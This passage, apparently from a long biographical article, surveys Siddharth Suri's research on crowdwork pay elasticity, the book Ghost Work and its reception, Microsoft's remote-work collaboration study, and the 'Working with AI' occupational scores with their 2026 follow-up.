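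Workers in the flexibility experiment were also insensitive to pay, though less so. A two-thirds increase in pay, from 3 to 5 cents, raised the number of completed tasks by only 22% with the one-minute limit and 16% with the one-day limit. The maximum of 100 tasks per person probably reduced both increases.

Mason and Suri's advice to start with low pay also looks different given these numbers. Starting low saves a researcher money because so few workers turn down a low offer.

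Later economists have treated the estimate as real but extreme. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, collected 73 studies of different labor markets and found a median elasticity of 1.9. Only a tenth of the estimates were below about 0.4. Dube and Naidu had worked on the Mechanical Turk study, but they and Caldwell described the settings of such experiments as "somewhat idiosyncratic labor markets" and noted that experiments usually capture short-run reactions. In one study from another labor market, the long-run elasticity was more than three times the short-run one. If a threefold difference held on Mechanical Turk, the long-run elasticity would be about 0.3, which would still be among the lowest estimates.

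In the simplest model, an employer who uses all its power pays a fraction of what the work is worth to it:

wage = value of the work × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

The wage would be about 66% of the value with an elasticity of 1.9, and about 9% with an elasticity of 0.1. These are the model's predictions, not estimates of what requesters actually paid. Caldwell and colleagues explained that employers may pay more than the model predicts because of minimum wages, ideas of fairness or the effect of pay on effort. They also pointed out that an employer can have this power even when it has many competitors, so the elasticity is better evidence of it than the concentration of tasks that Kingsley and colleagues had found.

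### The argument of Ghost Work

Gray and Suri brought these studies together for general readers in *Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass*, published in May 2019. The book reproduces the map of the workers' network and the chart of how people found the mapping task. Gray and Suri use "ghost work" to mean paid human work, routed through software, that users tend to mistake for automation. Some of it produces examples for training AI, such as labeled pictures. In other cases, a person steps in when software can't reliably make a decision. For instance, a worker named Ayesha had to complete identity checks while a timer counted down.

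Gray and Suri argued that companies that hire through an API mostly shift the costs of recruiting, training and keeping employees onto workers rather than eliminating them. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the time and effort spent finding work, arranging it and securing payment. Joan, a worker in Houston, constantly refreshed the list of tasks to find new ones, and after years of practice she could earn about $40 in a ten-hour day. In a 2016 national survey by Gray and Suri with Pew Research, 30% of gig workers, a broader group than the people on the four platforms, said they had gone unpaid for work at least once.

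Gray and Suri also argued that automation keeps creating new tasks for people, because each advance leaves something that machines can't yet do. In the 19th century, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make by hand the shirt parts that were too delicate for the factory. Search companies now hire people to judge whether new ranking software gives useful results. Individual tasks disappear, but others replace them, usually as temporary work.

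The book presents LeadGenius and Amara as models for better platforms. LeadGenius had a minimum wage, mentors and set hours, and it paid team leaders to answer other workers' questions. Amara put translators into teams and let them choose between paid and volunteer work. Suri told GeekWire that he wanted Mechanical Turk and similar sites to have better search, reputations for requesters as well as workers, and a way to negotiate pay.

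Other remedies would need new laws or institutions. Gray and Suri wanted workers to be able to take their reputations from one platform to another, and wanted penalties for employers who paid late or not at all. They also proposed a new legal definition of employment, benefits that did not depend on a full-time job, and unions or similar bodies that would match workers with jobs and resolve disputes.

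### Reception and objections

In a 2019 review, Publishers Weekly called *Ghost Work* a "compassionate and informative study". Bodie also praised the book's portraits of workers, but found its proposed definition of employment frustratingly vague, because Gray and Suri said little more than that it should not focus on full-time work. He thought a good starting point would have been the definition in existing minimum-wage law, which broadly defines employment as to "suffer or permit to work". He also found mistakes in the book's legal history, which confused rules about who could join a union with rules about who was entitled to a minimum wage.

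The book's evidence is much stronger on how ghost work operates than on how much of it there is. The estimates in the reader's guide range from about 0.5% of working US adults in the gig economy to 8% of working-age adults who had earned money from tasks online or offline. These estimates measure different things, and some mainly cover ride-hailing. The guide also includes a projection that 60% of the world's jobs could become on-demand gig work by 2055. That projection depends on trends continuing for decades, and the studies of four platforms don't support a forecast of that size.

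The claim that automation will keep creating human tasks is also hard to prove. Automation has done so repeatedly in the past, but that does not mean it must continue to. According to Jotwell, Gray and Suri thought people would always be necessary, but in his interview with GeekWire, Suri limited the claim to the foreseeable future.

A further concern is that Gray and Suri, both Microsoft employees, were studying a Microsoft platform, UHRS. Publishers Weekly mentioned their employer without objecting. Their surveys and interviews included UHRS workers, but the measurements of requesters' market power and of the value of flexibility all came from Amazon's platform. Those measurements therefore don't show how much power Microsoft had over UHRS workers.

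The authors come closest to replying when they criticize Microsoft's past. The book describes the company's "permatemps", temporary workers who for years did virtually the same jobs as permanent staff. Some sued in 1992, and about 8,000 shared a $97 million settlement in 2000. Gray told GeekWire that the settlement was a lost opportunity because no court decided what such workers were owed. She also credited Microsoft and Google with requiring the firms that supplied their contract workers to provide benefits such as paid leave and health care.

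## Microsoft Research, 2020 to 2026: remote work and the effects of AI

After *Ghost Work*, Suri joined a study of Microsoft's employees, whom the company told to work from home in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Longqi Yang led the study, and Suri was one of its 11 authors. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2021), Yang, Holtz and colleagues used company records to find out how the move changed who worked with whom.

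### Remote work at Microsoft

The study covered about 61,000 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*. The records showed how long people spent in meetings and calls, how many messages they sent and whom they worked with, but not what they said or wrote.

When employees moved to remote work that spring, schools also closed, and many people were anxious or had relatives to look after. The researchers could separate these effects from those of remote work because 18% of employees had already worked remotely, according to *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021), a news release from the University of California, Berkeley. They matched these employees with office workers in similar jobs and assumed that the pandemic itself affected both groups alike. They then attributed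 any further change among the office workers to remote work.

Suppose, hypothetically, that weekly meeting time rose by three hours among people who had always worked at home and by two hours among those who had just moved there. Remote work would then have reduced meeting time by an hour, even though both groups spent more time in meetings. In the actual study, many people had more meetings during the pandemic, but Yang and colleagues estimated that remote work reduced total hours in meetings and calls by 5%.

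The largest effect of remote work was to reduce the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about 25%. Connections within groups increased, and employees added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Many of these effects depended as much on whether an employee's colleagues worked remotely as on whether the employee did. Bringing only some employees back to the office would therefore reduce the effects but not remove them.

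The assumption that the pandemic affected both groups alike is questionable. People who had long worked at home probably already had a desk and a routine, so the upheaval may have disrupted their work less. The records also stop about three months after the move. Yang and colleagues worried that less contact between groups would harm innovation, but they measured communication, not what people produced.

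### How *Working with AI* scored occupations

Suri next studied how generative AI, which produces text, images and code, might change work. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to predict which jobs AI could help with. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson, Sonia Jaffe, Will Wang, Scott Counts and Suri looked at what people were already using AI for. The figures here come from the paper's revised version.

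They analyzed 200,000 anonymized US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

To connect conversations with jobs, the researchers used O*NET, a US database that divides each occupation into tasks and groups the tasks into 332 broader work activities, such as editing documents. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify which activities matched the user's goal in each conversation and, separately, which matched the AI's action. If someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, but the AI's action is to advise someone about technology. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no activities in common.

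This distinction separates jobs that AI might help a worker do from jobs that AI might partly do itself. Fast-food cooks ranked above 83% of occupations on user goals but only 6% on AI actions, since people ask chatbots about cooking but chatbots can't cook. Fitness instructors ranked above 17% on user goals and 75% on AI actions, because chatbots do explain and coach.

The researchers then calculated an AI applicability score, which measures how far the observed AI use covers an occupation's activities. For user goals, the formula is:

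user-goal score = sum of (weight × completion rate × scope share) over the occupation's activities

The weight is the activity's share of the job, based on how important and relevant workers say its tasks are. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, as classified by a smaller language model. The scope share is the share of conversations in which the AI showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use.

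Here is an invented example for an office clerk with three activities:

| Activity | Weight | Common enough to count? | Completion rate | Scope share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | 0.5 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Answering customers | 0.3 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Moving boxes | 0.2 | No | – | – | 0 |

The clerk's user-goal score is 0.39. The AI-action score uses the same formula but leaves out physical tasks. If the clerk's AI-action score were 0.25, the overall score would be the average of the two, 0.32.

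The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so a score of 0.32 does not mean that AI can do 32% of the job. Tomlinson and colleagues showed that almost no US workers would have half their work covered if an activity had to make up 1% of use to count, but almost all would if it needed only 0.01%. The order of the occupations changes much less, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing occupations.

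The labels were also imprecise. Three authors labeled 195 conversations by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at about 0.51 and with GPT-4o at about 0.40. Agreement about scope was weaker, but the ranking depends mostly on which activities pass the threshold, so poor scope ratings have a limited effect on it.

### High and low scores

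The table shows the seven highest-scoring occupations and seven of the lowest.

| Highest | Score | Among the lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.49 | Water treatment plant operators | 0.00 |
| Historians | 0.46 | Pile driver operators | 0.00 |
| Writers and authors | 0.45 | Orderlies | 0.00 |
| Sales representatives of services | 0.45 | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.01 |
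| Programmers of computer-controlled machine tools | 0.42 | Roofers | 0.01 |
| Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys | 0.41 | Dishwashers | 0.02 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.41 | Phlebotomists, who draw blood | 0.02 |

Most of the high scores are for jobs that involve gathering, writing or explaining information. A few results are odd. For example, the occupation of model scored 0.337, slightly higher than computer support specialist at 0.334. O*NET's activities are broad, and a chatbot can help with an activity in general without helping much with how it is done in a particular job.

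Other results reflect what Copilot could do in 2024. Graphic designers would have ranked in the top 3% of occupations if the score had depended only on which activities people used Copilot for. They ranked in the middle because Copilot often failed at visual design. Better image tools could raise their ranking.

The scores had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match) with predictions that Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. For those predictions, six annotators had estimated how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. Observed use broadly supported the predictions, although some of the agreement may be because both studies relied on O*NET. Tomlinson and colleagues thought the annotators had underestimated AI's relevance to some jobs, including proofreading and software development.

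The correlation with wages was only 0.13, so differences in pay account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Earlier studies had found that AI was mainly relevant to well-paid jobs, but many of them counted every occupation equally. Tomlinson and colleagues gave occupations with more workers more weight, and several of the largest are sales and office jobs with low pay and high scores. Without that weighting, the correlation rose to 0.17 for user goals and 0.32 for AI actions.

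### The press and the 40 jobs

The paper included a table of the 40 highest-scoring occupations, which some of the press treated as a list of jobs that AI would eliminate. One example is Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles, according to Microsoft's latest research* (2025). The outlet later added a comment from Tomlinson, who also told Fortune that the study was about where AI might change how people work, not about replacing jobs. Futurism was more careful and quoted the researchers' warning that their measurement was "only a snapshot in time".

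In August 2025 the researchers replied in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, which appeared under all five names, according to Microsoft's *News & features*. They wrote that their study drew no conclusions about jobs disappearing and that their method was unlikely to settle the question. They gave several reasons:

- O*NET lists a job's activities but leaves out much of the judgment and context that the job requires. Someone who writes reports, for example, also needs to know the subject and deal with colleagues.
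- People use different chatbots for different purposes, and Copilot's users may not be typical.
- It is very hard to tell whether someone is using a chatbot for work or leisure.
- The study covered only chatbots, not other forms of AI.

Gizmodo was skeptical of such assurances because Microsoft has an interest in playing down the disruption its products may cause. That is a fair reason to want independent evidence, but the researchers' point about their own scores is sound. *Working with AI* gives the example of cash machines, which took over a central part of bank tellers' work. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. We can't tell from a high score whether a job will follow that pattern or disappear, so the scores aren't evidence that a job is safe either.

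### Official use and the 2026 follow-up

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now uses the scores in its career information. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five sources to classify occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure to AI. Three of the sources predict what AI could do, and the other two, from Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic, measure how people use it.

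BLS ranked the occupations within each source, then took each occupation's median rank across the three predictions and, separately, across the two measures of use. The median of two numbers is their average, so the Microsoft scores make up half of the measure of observed use. An algorithm then sorted the occupations into the four categories.

BLS also warns that exposure is not a forecast of job losses. For example, data scientists are among the 40 highest-scoring occupations in *Working with AI*, yet BLS expects their number to grow by 35%, according to TechInformed. Customer service representatives score slightly higher, and BLS expects computers to handle more of their conversations with customers.

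The main weakness of *Working with AI* is its age. AI models have improved dramatically since 2024, as Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged in their revision. The same five researchers and seven colleagues applied the method to newer data in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They measured work activities in 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They estimated that 82% to 89% of use was for work, which largely avoids the earlier problem of separating work from leisure.

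Computer and mathematical occupations scored 0.64 in the 2026 data, compared with 0.29 in the 2024 data. The data and methods changed too much to conclude that AI became twice as useful to programmers in two years. The 2024 data came from a free chatbot in the United States, while the 2026 data came from business customers in many countries. Counts and colleagues also used a different language model to label the conversations and considered only the 20 most likely activities for each one.

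The general pattern was the same in both studies. Occupations that mainly involve information scored at least 0.40 in the new data, and mainly physical ones scored 0.25 or less. Editing was by far the most common user goal, at 22%. Even in information-heavy industries, much of the work was missing from the Copilot data. In consulting, for example, activities that made up an estimated 47% of the work were too rare in the data to count.

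Counts and colleagues also found signs that people were changing how they used the assistant. Between June and September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of use, while requests to improve existing text and other content rose from about 22% to 28.5%. Because these are shares of total use, people may have looked up just as much information as before. The study covered only chat, so it missed help that people got inside a document. It also provides little evidence about AI agents, which can carry out many steps of a task on their own and which Tomlinson and colleagues considered a particularly important advance.

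### Suri's views on AI, 2019 to 2026

When *Ghost Work* came out in 2019, Suri told GeekWire that machines were "currently very far from human intelligence". He didn't know if they would ever reach it, and thought people were many decades from finding out. Gray believed computers could never emulate human intellect. Suri said both views left out how AI would develop in the meantime, and that AI would need human labor for the foreseeable future.

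In 2024 Suri published an essay, "Defining our future with generative AI", in *Nature Computational Science*. That year he was also one of about 30 authors of a review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*. In it, Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues argued that AI would probably do both good and harm, but that neither was inevitable. They wanted to help policymakers get the benefits with less harm to people and society. In their 2025 reply to the press, Suri and his co-authors similarly favored using AI in ways that complement people's strengths.

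In September 2026, Suri's Microsoft profile still described him as having "recently joined" the Redmond laboratory, but that wording may be several years old, since the latest work the profile mentions is *Ghost Work*. He spent June 2026 as a writing resident at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. He opened the residency with an online talk on June 5, according to Paris IAS's *Measuring and Shaping the Effects of AI on Society* (2026).

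The Paris project was to examine AI's effects on one area of society, such as education, the economy or health, and develop ways to measure them. It aimed to help steer those effects toward "broadly positive and equitable outcomes", according to the institute's profile of Suri. The project description also says that language models let machines do things that were previously difficult or impossible.

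Suri's view in 2019 was very different. "Very far from human intelligence" is no longer a good description of AI systems that write text and code and carry out long tasks as agents. His estimate of many decades also looks much too long. He had doubted that anyone could know the answer because people understood so little about cognition, but AI improved without that understanding.

His expectation about human labor has held up better, though AI now does some of the work he had in mind. For the flexibility experiments, Suri and his colleagues paid crowdworkers to classify product reviews. For *Working with AI*, GPT-4o labeled 200,000 conversations, and people labeled only 195 to check it, partly because privacy prevented the researchers from showing the conversations to outside workers. But the sources that BLS used show a similar change. A 2021 study used people on Mechanical Turk, which has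 since closed, to judge how AI related to workers' abilities, while one of the later studies used a language model to rate the tasks.

*Working with AI* still needed people. The researchers used their own labels and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge whether the models' labels made sense. Unlike crowdworkers, those users weren't paid for their ratings. This doesn't show whether the total amount of paid human work behind AI has fallen, because simple labeling is only one kind of ghost work.
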